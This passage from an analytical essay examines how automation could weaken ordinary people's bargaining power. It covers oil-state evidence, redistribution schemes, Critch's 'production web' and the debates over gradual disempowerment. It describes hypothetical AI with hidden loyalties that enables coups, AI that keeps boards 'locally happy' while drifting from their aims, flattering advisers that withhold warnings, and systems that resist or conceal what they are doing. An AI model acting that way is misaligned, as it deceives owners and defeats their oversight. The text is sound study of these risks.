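The supplier of the AI can command machines that it does not own. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on how automation could weaken ordinary people's bargaining power, Drago and Laine (2025) expect the whole economy to depend on AI companies, which would collect payments from every business that replaces its workers. A regulator could still order such a company to share its keys, much as the FTC has ordered Deere to share its repair tools.

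*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a scenario in which regulators lose their power over robotics firms. The firms acquire robot fleets that can mine, manufacture and reproduce themselves, their staff become more loyal to their employers than to their countries, and the firms end up at war with governments. The paper presents this as a possibility and does not estimate its likelihood. It does identify a condition to watch for, which is a firm's ability to supply and defend itself, because a government has much less power over such a firm.

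Companies are already legal persons that own property and sign contracts, so legal personality for machines would not be entirely new. But people own companies, while a robot that owned itself would have no shareholders. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robots join the workforce as legal persons around 2030, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They become the main consumers and most of the voters, and solar panels replace the farmland that people need. A legislature could grant these rights separately, for example by allowing a machine to sign contracts without letting it vote or keep what it earned.

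### The bargain between owners and everyone else

People who own none of the machines would have to rely on whoever did. Drago and Laine argue that owners and rulers would by default have little reason to share. Their argument has three premises:

1. Rulers and owners provide for people largely because they need their work, taxes and military service, or because people can threaten their hold on power.
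2. AI and robots will remove the need for people's work, taxes and service.
3. Votes, laws and goodwill will not make up for the loss.

If all three are true, rulers and owners will provide less.

Much of the first premise is true. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools and roads, because workers earn more when they are educated and can get to work. Silicon Valley companies have done their engineers' laundry to keep competitors from hiring them away. But Drago and Laine also credit liberal ideas and greater wealth with making states care more about their people, and automation would not obviously undo either. Governments also pay pensions for decades to people who will never work again. They can hardly expect to recover that money in future taxes, so votes and a belief that old people deserve support must explain some of it.

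The second premise depends on how complete automation becomes. Workers' bargaining power depends on how much would be lost if they stopped work, which can be a lot even when they work few hours. On the modelled Indiana farm, the owner could lose much of the crop if the few hired workers refused to come in harvest week. Those workers would have far less power if a hundred unemployed neighbours could do the same job. Partial automation can therefore give a few workers with rare skills more bargaining power while weakening everyone else's.

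A common objection to this premise is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that nobody in power would have an incentive to fund the schools. Their reply is convincing only if the government answers to its sources of revenue and can ignore parents, so it depends on the third premise.

They defend the third premise partly by pointing to competition. A state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that let them reinvest the money. People without wages would also have less money for campaigns and lawsuits. These are reasons to expect votes to have less influence, but they do not show that votes would have none.

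The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are more hopeful. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they observe that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. They think societies could deliberately spread enough power for everyone to have a say, just as people whose jobs no longer keep them fit can go to the gym, but they don't describe how this would work. Their example of destructive power is a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him, and few people would want a political system based on such threats. Robot police would also make milder forms of disruption, such as strikes and riots, easier to suppress.

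Drago and Laine suggest checking whether the bargain is changing by looking at where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue on average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If taxes on AI companies came to provide as large a share as oil does in those countries, governments would have less financial reason to care whether ordinary people prospered.

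### What happened in countries with oil

Oil provides a partial test, because a government funded by oil needs less of its people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces.

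Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that countries with and without oil may differ in other ways, so an oil state might have been a dictatorship even without oil. They therefore followed each country over time, using records that go back as far as 1800, and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. In some tests, greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

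Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appears in the same data from about the end of the 1970s onward. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit, but during the 1970s many governments took control of their oil. If this is right, oil is bad for democracy mainly when the money goes straight to the ruler. That fits the leverage argument quite well, although an effect confined to a few decades is a weak basis for predictions about a very different economy.

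Oil rulers have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil wealth.

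Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they believe it will help them survive. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 in the middle of a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, so he had good reason to want popular support. His example shows that a ruler in an automated economy may still provide for people whose taxes he hardly needs. But fear of revolt was probably part of the reason in Oman, and a ruler with a robot army would have less reason to fear a revolt.

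Norway managed its oil without any such threat. Its sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund built from oil income, is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that the country already had a stable democracy, capable officials and little corruption when it discovered oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

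This suggests that countries with strong institutions have a much better chance of sharing the income from machines, particularly if they act before that income becomes large. But Norway's experience does not show what would happen under full automation, because most of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil and it still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace people in all three roles, which no oil boom has done.

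### Fewer people to say no

Rulers have needed helpers even to seize power illegally. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet president, but their coup collapsed within days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that if AI did the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could take over without persuading many people to help.

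They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obeyed only him. Somebody at an AI company might secretly train a model to serve one person, and the hidden loyalty could spread if that model helped build its successors or if an army bought it. A small group might also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a coup, find weaknesses in military computers or design weapons. They recommend rules against AI that is loyal to individuals, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to powerful systems among several bodies that can check one another.

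Drago and Laine are less sure that coups would become easier. They agree that fewer people would have to go along with a military order, but they add that software could enforce the rules on who may give orders more strictly than custom does among human officers. This would probably make a coup harder for a rebellious colonel, but it would do much less to stop a president or a company that wrote the rules. The danger also depends on engineers being able to make AI reliably loyal, and on no rival having equally capable machines.

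This argument holds with far less automation than the argument about bargaining. A country might still depend on millions of farmers and nurses when its army and police no longer needed many people. People could then lose their influence before their jobs, the reverse of the usual order.

### Would a few families end up with everything?

The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets less use from a third hammer, so as owners accumulate equipment, each new piece earns less and the workers who can use it earn more. Project Syndicate reports a similar objection from the economist Matthew Rognlie, who argued that concentrating capital is partly self-correcting because it reduces the rate of profit by a larger proportion.

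If machines could do all the work, Trammell and Patel argue, extra machines would remain useful even without more workers to operate them, and the share of income going to their owners would approach 100%. Small differences in saving would then lead to large differences in wealth over time. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and both earn 10% a year on it, but one saves 80% of its income and the other saves 50%. Their fortunes will grow by 8% and 5% a year, so after a century the first family will be nearly 17 times as rich as the second. The second family will still be over 130 times richer than when it started, while a third family that started with nothing and could no longer earn wages would still have nothing.

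Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), Trammell and Patel put American incomes before redistribution at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and publicly traded shares at over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a boom in robots would add little to the value of a cheap house in Kansas City. The fastest-growing companies may also be closed to small investors. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

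Much of the dispute over this forecast is about whether people remain a bottleneck. Trammell and Patel accept that if customers still wanted some things that only people could provide, wages could rise and workers' share of income might even grow. Rognlie's self-correction would then keep working. Concentration could therefore rise or fall in a highly automated economy, depending on how valuable the remaining human tasks were.

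Fortunes also might not last, since heirs spend money, divide it among their children and give it away. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital, and they point out that somebody who wasted a fortune could not rebuild it by working. Their forecast also requires courts to keep protecting the property of a shrinking group of owners for generations, which seems its weakest point. Voters might change the law, and if a few people did take control of a state's machines, they could seize rich people's shares as easily as anyone else's.

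*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026), by contrast, concludes that the owners' rate of profit falls towards zero as AI replaces the last workers. It assumes, following the labour theory of value, that only human work creates new value. This does not mean that owners would become poor. In the bread economy, a loaf made without human work still sells for 2, and somebody still receives the money.

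### Ways to share the proceeds

Suppose the district's machines earn 1,000 a year for their owners and the 100 residents own nothing. A 20% tax on that income could pay each resident a basic income of 2. Residents could also get 2 each from a public fund that owned a fifth of the machines, or from owning 0.2% of the machines each. The payments are the same at first, but the three arrangements differ in who could stop the payments and who would have a say in running the machines.

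Taxing capital would raise money and slow the growth of large fortunes. In the example of the two families, an annual tax of about 2.8% on the richer family's wealth would stop the gap from widening. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital but admit that it would discourage saving. Reduced saving would do more harm than it does today, because it would slow growth in an economy where machines build machines.

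Owners could also invest in a country with lower taxes. In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor starts with equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all new money in the other country, that country has twice as much of the capital after around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes a year. They conclude that the tax would need international agreement, but a tax haven that attracted enough robot factories could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

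Some taxes would be harder to avoid or would do less harm. Trammell and Patel recommend taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, because people seem to care less about what they leave to heirs than about their own future spending. A tax on land would be hard to avoid because land cannot move abroad. But land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of income worldwide, which is the most a tax on them could raise. Trammell and Patel rightly say that this is too little to prevent extreme inequality. It might still prevent poverty. If automation made an economy ten times larger, 5% of its income shared equally would give each person half of today's average income, provided that the population and the share going to resources stayed the same.

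A public wealth fund avoids some of these problems because the state owns the investments and does not have to pursue taxpayers. It can also buy shares abroad, as Norway's fund does, so a country without chip factories could still profit from them. But the fund needs money to buy the shares before they become expensive, and people have to trust future politicians to leave it alone. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap.

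Giving people their own shares would make the payments harder to cancel, because the government would have to take away private property. But people could sell their shares. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, many poor people sold theirs cheaply. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using their shares to pay for an operation or start a business. Trammell and Patel mention a milder restriction, a limit on how fast people could spend their capital.

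Basic income is the simplest of these policies to explain and probably the easiest to repeal. Trials can show what people do with the money, but not whether a government that no longer needed its people would keep paying them. Drago and Laine also doubt that today's indebted governments could afford it until robots have made the economy much larger. They add that states would find it hard to extend payments to foreigners. This matters because poor countries that caught up with rich ones did so mostly by making better use of their workers, and Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working under full automation. A flat tax on consumption could fund a basic income without discouraging saving, but they point out that it would not stop a few people from ending up with all the capital.

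Full public ownership would deal directly with the concentration of capital in private hands. Trammell and Patel say that if people cared only about sharing income, the state might as well own all the capital and divide the proceeds equally. The objection is that one organisation would then control the machines, the army and everybody's food. If Andersen and Ross are right about oil, giving the income directly to a government is safe only where people can already hold that government to account. Ownership by many separate towns or cooperatives would reduce the danger but would be somewhat less efficient.

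Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically necessary. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them, and eventually AI that each person controls. Trammell and Patel think there is no hope of preserving the need for human labour permanently, and competition between companies makes their case strong. Delaying the loss of that need could still be useful, since Norway's experience suggests that a new source of income is easier to share when good institutions already exist.

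None of these schemes would by itself give the residents technical command. If each resident owned 0.2% of the tractors but a supplier could still disable the software, they would be in much the same position as Deere's customers. They would also need the right to keep running their software if the supplier withdrew, a working copy of it, and somebody who knew how to install it.

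## Could people lose direction while they still hold the legal titles?

The residents of the farming district could own every tractor, hold a working copy of the software and still lose direction, which is the ability to set and change the machines' goals. Suppose the residents need a week to discuss each change of plan, while the automated farms next door change theirs in seconds and win the contracts. The residents might let the software decide small matters, then large ones, and find some years later that they could no longer afford to overrule it.

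Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks competition could leave people legally owning a whole economy that they no longer direct. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors think people could also stop directing governments and culture. Their critics doubt that people who own loyal machines would let this happen.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells a story in which humanity dies out, though no single person, company or machine is the cause. The story begins with technology companies selling software that analyses a firm's cash flow, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle some quarrels. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so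 most firms automate more of their management, and some automate the chief executive's job too.

The most automated firms can close deals faster than the rest, and over time they trade more with one another. They include suppliers of materials, builders, property companies and utilities, as well as new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this group a production web, because its members supply one another and need nothing from companies outside it. One member firm develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the workers at most of these firms, and the workers have left with generous retirement packages.

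People still sit on the boards. Each firm now aims roughly to maximise production in its industry, but its exact goals are encoded in a large network of parameters that nobody can read. Developers once tuned those parameters for productive business practices. The firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that it is hard to prove in court that the firms do any harm. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

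By the time people agree that the firms are working against them, they rely on the firms for basic needs. In one version, some citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, but officials see no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

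Critch tells the story three times, with different details but the same ending. In the second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the firms are spending and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or fall behind.

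Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Competitive pressure similarly keeps the production web on course. He concludes that correcting or closing one company's AI would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

The three versions differ in who automates first, but they all assume that slower firms lose business quickly. How quickly they lose it varies a great deal between industries. On the modelled Indiana farm, an owner who could find workers earned more without driverless machines. Large, inefficient companies can also survive for years, particularly if customers are loyal or regulators keep rivals out. The pressure would probably be strongest in trades where speed wins contracts, and boards in those trades would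 also have the least time to think.

### Why would a loyal machine stop serving its owners?

In a long exchange in the story's comments, Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, asked what had happened to the owners' interests. He pointed out that a firm run by aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what the owners want, would also automate fully, join the same network of trades and produce just as efficiently. It would then pass the proceeds to its shareholders.

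He argued that competition can explain why firms produce and invest so much, but not why their owners never see the benefit. People already compete and trade, and they mostly produce things to get something they want. If the machines in Critch's story can keep factories supplied with electricity, machines loyal to people could put the same effort into supplying food and clean air.

Christiano also asked why an aligned AI chief executive would not explain to the board what was happening. Even if no firm could fix the problem alone, each would gain from warning its owners, because the owners were heading for a disaster that the AI was supposed to prevent.

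Critch replied that the boards themselves would give up the meetings. At first the automated chief executive reports regularly, and the directors correct it. Then they notice that the meetings slow the company down, and they tell the AI to act without waiting for review. The AI may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead, reasoning that "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards fail to agree to stop together, and Critch mentions competition law as one obstacle.

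To see how this trap works, suppose two rival companies are each worth 10 a year to their owners if both hold weekly reviews. If only one drops the reviews, it wins customers and is worth 13, while the slower company is worth 6. If both drop them, neither wins customers from the other, and each is worth only 8 because the machines' decisions suit the owners less well.

| Value to the first company's owners | Rival keeps reviews | Rival drops reviews |
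|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own reviews | 10 | 6 |
| Drops its own reviews | 13 | 8 |

The first company's owners gain by dropping the reviews whatever the rival does. They get 13 instead of 10 if the rival keeps its reviews, and 8 instead of 6 if it drops them. The rival's owners are in the same position, so both companies drop the reviews and end up with 8, although they would have had 10 if both had kept them. A law requiring reviews at every company would solve this, unless companies could move to a country without such a law, as they do in Critch's third version.

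Christiano's answer in effect disputes the figure of 8. He said that an AI that keeps the directors "locally happy" while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment, not a slight imperfection. If the AI understood what the owners wanted and kept pursuing it unsupervised, they would lose nothing by dropping the reviews. Both companies might then be worth 10 or more, and the boards would not need a bargain.

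Christiano seems right that the trap exists only if the machines need the reviews. But companies may well deploy machines that need them, because those will probably come first and a rival may already be using them. Another participant, who mostly agreed with Christiano, said competition was the main reason anyone would give a poorly aligned system enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

Blame also depends on how much work a review takes. A third participant suggested that Critch was imagining reviews that a small team could finish in a couple of days, in which case the AI would be only slightly off course and the real failure would be the decision to stop checking. If a review took nearly as much work as training the system, it would be more natural to blame the AI.

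The two men disagreed about what researchers should work on. Christiano thought better alignment was the easiest way to reduce the danger. Critch thought companies would try hard to make their AI obey them anyway, so an extra researcher could do more good by working out how rival companies and countries could agree to slow down.

### What it costs to keep human aims

Critch's second argument does not depend on reviews. He expects that organisations that aim only to acquire more resources will tend to beat those with other aims, such as good relationships between people and their children, because spending on anything but growth puts an organisation at a disadvantage.

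Christiano thought that this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if one group saved 95% of its income while everyone else saved 99%, the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall would be closer to a third, because the group's income would grow about 6,900-fold (10,000 to the power 0.95/0.99), or 69% as much as the economy. The 5% that the group spent on itself would then be worth about 345 times its original income.

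The group does less well if it spends half its income. Its income then grows about 105-fold over the same period, which would still make everyone in it very rich by present standards, but its share of the economy falls to about 1% of what it was. So if their property rights still held, people could have far more to live on but much less influence over what the economy does.

Critch accepted that supporting people would take few resources in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, when the advantage of ignoring human values might be larger. He imagined two countries that both want to preserve those values. In one, a faction that favours fully automated companies gains influence and makes the country more productive. The other country feels threatened and lets a similar faction grow. No single step is alarming enough for the two governments to negotiate over it.

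Critch added that the two factions might cooperate more easily than the countries around them, because they share one simple aim. Christiano saw no reason why they would. An American manufacturer that gave its know-how to a Chinese rival would lose money, so competition would weed out such generosity. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. They might, but the owners of both would gain too, so such a deal does not explain how the owners lose out.

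Governments are the other difficulty for this argument. The participant who had sided with Christiano noted that the United States, its main allies and China account for about two-fifths of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI industry. Their governments already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would know that they were about to die along with everyone else, and there would be few enough leaders to make a deal. Critch still put the chance of such a fatal race between two or more cultures this century at 10% or more.

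### Small errors and a million decisions

Critch also objected to calling a system simply "aligned" or "misaligned". He thinks of alignment as a quantity, and warned against treating a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero. A company that was 99.99% faithful to its owners in each decision could seemingly end up with no loyalty to them.

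The calculation assumes that every error compounds the previous ones and that nobody corrects them. Suppose instead that the company makes 1,000 decisions a day, each preserving 99.99% of the remaining alignment, and that a review restores full alignment.

| Time between reviews | Decisions between reviews | Alignment just before each review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 90% |
| 10 days | 10,000 | 37% |
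| 30 days | 30,000 | 5% |
| No reviews for 1,000 days | 1,000,000 | Practically 0% |

With daily reviews, the company could make a million or a billion decisions without its alignment falling below 90%. Even if correction closed only 0.1% of the remaining gap after each decision, alignment would settle at about 91%. Whether an error rate of one in ten thousand is harmless or ruinous therefore depends on how quickly errors get corrected.

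This partly supports Critch's argument, because the boards he describes give up the reviews that kept errors from accumulating. But correction could also come from customer complaints, court-awarded damages, or a second AI that checks the first. An AI that wanted to be corrected might also look for its own mistakes. Critch doubted that a nearly aligned system would correct itself in this way until it was fully aligned, though he didn't estimate how close to alignment it would have to start.

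Random errors would partly cancel out, but competition would push a whole industry to err in the same direction, towards faster production.

Reviews don't help with damage that people can't undo. If a decision has a 0.9999 chance of doing no permanent harm, a million decisions will cause about 100 permanent harms, however often the board meets. Most business decisions, such as ordering too many bolts, are easy to reverse, but some, such as draining the aquifer under a farming district, are not. The most important figure is therefore how often machines make irreversible mistakes, which Critch's arithmetic does not give.

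### Institutions that serve people because they need them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that does not require a production web or an AI that seeks power. The title is their term for people losing influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines replace them, without any sudden takeover.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer some of them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly without harming themselves. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If machines did the work, the dependence would disappear, and votes and purchases might also lose much of their force.

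People influence the economy through their work and their spending, and each supports the other. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. A person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all wanted wages, and because the customer earned a wage too. If people lost their wages, most would have less to spend unless there was a great deal of redistribution, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. Companies and workers might also stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace, which would leave fewer people able to compete with the machines.

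The argument that people could lose direction of the state is largely the leverage argument that Drago and Laine make about taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and his co-authors add that the law could become hard for people to use. If AI drafted and interpreted most legislation, citizens might need AI to find out their rights. Politicians would still vote on bills, but they might rely on AI to understand them.

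The paper's most original argument is about culture. Ideas, customs and beliefs have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined its community tended to die out with it, which set a rough limit on how harmful a belief could become. If AI systems wrote, recommended and even consumed much of a society's culture, an idea might spread widely while doing people great harm.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the stories became training material for later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models reproduce the same personality. Sydney did little damage, and people who found it fascinating did most of the early spreading. Still, a pattern that machines reproduce so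 easily could probably survive with much less human interest.

The paper separates relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy, like the group that spent half its income. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because machines can outbid them for land and energy. Economic growth might hide relative disempowerment, since incomes and public services could be improving while it happens.

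Kulveit and his co-authors think the economy, state and culture could fail to keep one another in check, though people usually expect them to. Suppose that companies replace their workers, and the government taxes the machines to pay everyone an income. People then depend on the government for their income, but the government no longer depends on taxing their work. Meanwhile, the companies use their profits to lobby for lighter rules and pay for media that praises automation. The tobacco industry influenced both policy and public attitudes in much this way for decades, with far less money than these companies would have.

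But the same connections could also keep things as they are. Voters who still had power could tax the companies, and in a culture that valued human choice, politicians who gave it up could lose support. The paper's answer is that incentives mostly favor giving AI more to do, because companies, governments and individuals each gain something by handing over tasks. They do gain by handing over work, but it is less obvious that they gain by handing over direction, since a shareholder can let a machine do all the work and still want the dividend.

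### Industries that have people as customers

Critch returned to the subject in 2024, calling his fear "industrial dehumanization". He expects companies to automate, one after another, a set of industries that could sustain an economy without people. Industries that machines need, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, would grow, while those that serve people, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, would decline.

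He gave a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first human-level AI systems and die out as a result. He gave another 50% to the gradual route, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote. Most of that 50% falls between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. This leaves a 15% chance of survival. These figures are his own judgements, and he did not derive them from a model or a record of similar events.

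Critch is pessimistic partly because he thinks some people would accept this outcome. He calls their willingness to see machines replace humanity "successionism". Some of them dislike humanity, some think of AI as humanity's children, and some care more about their own short-term goals. He guesses that 1% to 10% of people would tolerate the change and, based on conversations with hundreds of AI developers, that a similar share of developers already feel this way.

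This gives him a better answer to Christiano than he had in 2021. An AI could be perfectly loyal to an owner who did not mind if humanity died out, so nobody would need to explain how its loyalty failed. The weak point is that the other 90% or more would presumably object. The minority would have to become powerful enough to ignore the majority before the majority noticed, which makes this look more like a few people seizing control than everyone losing it.

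Critch's remedy is for countries to agree to permanently prioritize the industries that serve people. A company that sells medical care has a commercial reason to keep its patients alive and able to pay, so it would lobby for policies that do both. He calls the aim "regulatory capture on the part of humanity", with people acting as a special interest group against machines. He believes in the idea but also stands to gain from it, because he founded a healthcare AI company.

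A reader asked how people could keep such rules in force if they had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that people must keep some power over machines, almost by definition, if they are to survive, and that they have some as the final customers of healthcare. This does not fully answer the objection, because customers have influence only while they have money. People who have lost their wages will get money from investments or the government. Healthcare companies would have good reason to lobby for government payments, but they could not guarantee them.

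The machine industries might also outgrow the industries that serve people. Suppose each makes up half the economy, and the machine industries double every year while the others stay the same size. After five years, the industries that serve people would be only 3% of the economy. Their companies would be no poorer than before, but their lobbyists would face opponents with 32 times as much revenue. The proposal would work best if governments adopted it early, in laws that are hard to repeal, while people still had other kinds of power to defend those laws.

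### Would the people at the top lose control too?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups, criticizes the gradual disempowerment argument in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes. He thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either assume that the AI is misaligned or end with a few people holding most of the power. Both would be bad, but neither is a case of aligned AI leaving all of humanity without influence.

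He accepts that most people could lose their wages. But the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between cheap copies might drive those wages down to what the copies cost to run, or governments could tax them. People with money would also decide which films, books and ideas were worth paying for.

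Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would all lose control, because there are only dozens of them and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether their plans would leave them powerless. He guesses that everyone losing power despite good alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that millions of fairly well-aligned AIs working as researchers could fix the remaining flaws in their own alignment.

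Kulveit replied in the comments that a government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution, not the people nominally in charge of it. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Medieval kings had a large say in what their customs officers collected and could spend the proceeds. The authority is still called "His Majesty's", but the king no longer controls the money.

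Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and his son James II was driven out after he too defied Parliament. Later kings gave up power peacefully because they knew what had happened to the ones who refused. The example shows that a title can long outlast the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that people can lose power without anyone noticing.

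The argument about property is stronger. Davidson asked why state protection of people's savings would matter more than it does today. One reply was that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. If everyone lived on capital, a single confiscation could ruin them all. People would still own the machines on paper, but they would have no other way to support themselves if a court or an army stopped enforcing their claims.

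Kulveit also doubted that money protects people's preferences. Culture shapes what consumers want, although economists often treat their wants as given. Very rich people, for example, pick up opinions from anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money. Davidson answered that people would own the AI that produced the culture, and that people who followed ideas that badly harmed them would lose influence. Both arguments could be true, since an idea can mislead people about the distant future without making them less successful today.

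A defender of the paper imagined two competing groups. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and the other gives the same instruction but requires that people stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, the defender expected the first to win and its people to lose control. A critic replied that the second group's AI could use all the same methods and leave people to decide only how the gains are finally used. Feeding everyone takes about 1% of the world's output, so keeping people alive would hardly slow that AI down.

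The contest changes if alignment takes time. Suppose the second group is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, so its chance of winning is one half. If it stops for a month to align its AI, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of one third. If that month's work has an even chance of succeeding, the chance of winning with an aligned AI is one sixth. Competition is very harmful in this version, but the harm comes from having too little time for alignment, which was Christiano's original concern.

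Davidson then made the best case he could for the other side. He imagined AI systems that do not seek power but are not quite loyal, and that use most of what they produce for worthless purposes of their own. In his scenario, people buy AI that flatters them. Companies avoid selling models that give frank answers about the danger, because such models make the companies look bad, and politicians prefer advisers who praise their motives. Eventually even the companies' staff have no truthful AI to consult.

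This is a better answer to Christiano's question about the missing warning than the one Critch gave. The AI might not warn the board because the board had chosen one that didn't bring bad news. Davidson found the story more convincing than he expected but still doubted it. Businesses need accurate answers about most things, and he thinks honesty there might well carry over to the rest. At least some executives would also want to know if they were about to lose their companies.

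### What would tell the two sides apart

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI spends without supervision and the complexity of new laws. These figures would show how far delegation had gone but would not settle the dispute, because Davidson and Christiano also expect machines to make nearly all the decisions and think this could go well.

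The two sides differ over what happens when people ask for something the automated system would not otherwise choose. For example, the shareholders of a highly automated company might vote to halve its growth and double the dividend, or the residents of the farming district might vote for vegetables when cotton pays more.

| What happens after the request | Which view it supports |
|---|---|
| The system resists, delays or conceals what it is doing | The AI is misaligned, which is Christiano's explanation |
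| The system complies, but rivals take so much business that the owners back down | Competition overrides the owners, as Critch fears |
| The system complies and the owners can live with the cost | People still direct it |
| The system complies for a few large owners or officials but not for voters | Power is concentrating, as Davidson expects |

One such vote would prove little. Researchers would learn more by tracking what companies lose when they make similar requests over several years, as boards review their machines less often. If a company lost 2% of its customers by doubling the dividend one year and 30% by doing so a few years later, its owners would be losing direction even though the machines had carried out every instruction. Researchers could also compare companies that kept frequent reviews with rivals that dropped them. If the companies that kept reviewing held on to their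 customers, Critch's central mechanism would look weak.

The test could miss the cultural change that Kulveit and his co-authors describe. If AI had persuaded the residents that they wanted cotton, they would never ask for vegetables, and the machines would appear perfectly obedient. To detect this, researchers would need to compare the residents' wishes with those of similar people who had discussed the question without AI, and such people may become hard to find.

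## Can people supervise what they no longer know how to run?

The company boards in Critch's story gave up their reviews to keep pace with rivals. Boards that kept them would still need people who could recognise a bad decision, as would the residents of the automated farming district. Those who once set the gates by hand will retire, and their successors may know the work only from a screen. Pilots, doctors and plant operators have already moved partly from doing a job to watching a machine do it. Most of the people tested in studies had first learned the job by hand, so the residents' successors may well do worse than they did.

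### Rare emergencies and no practice

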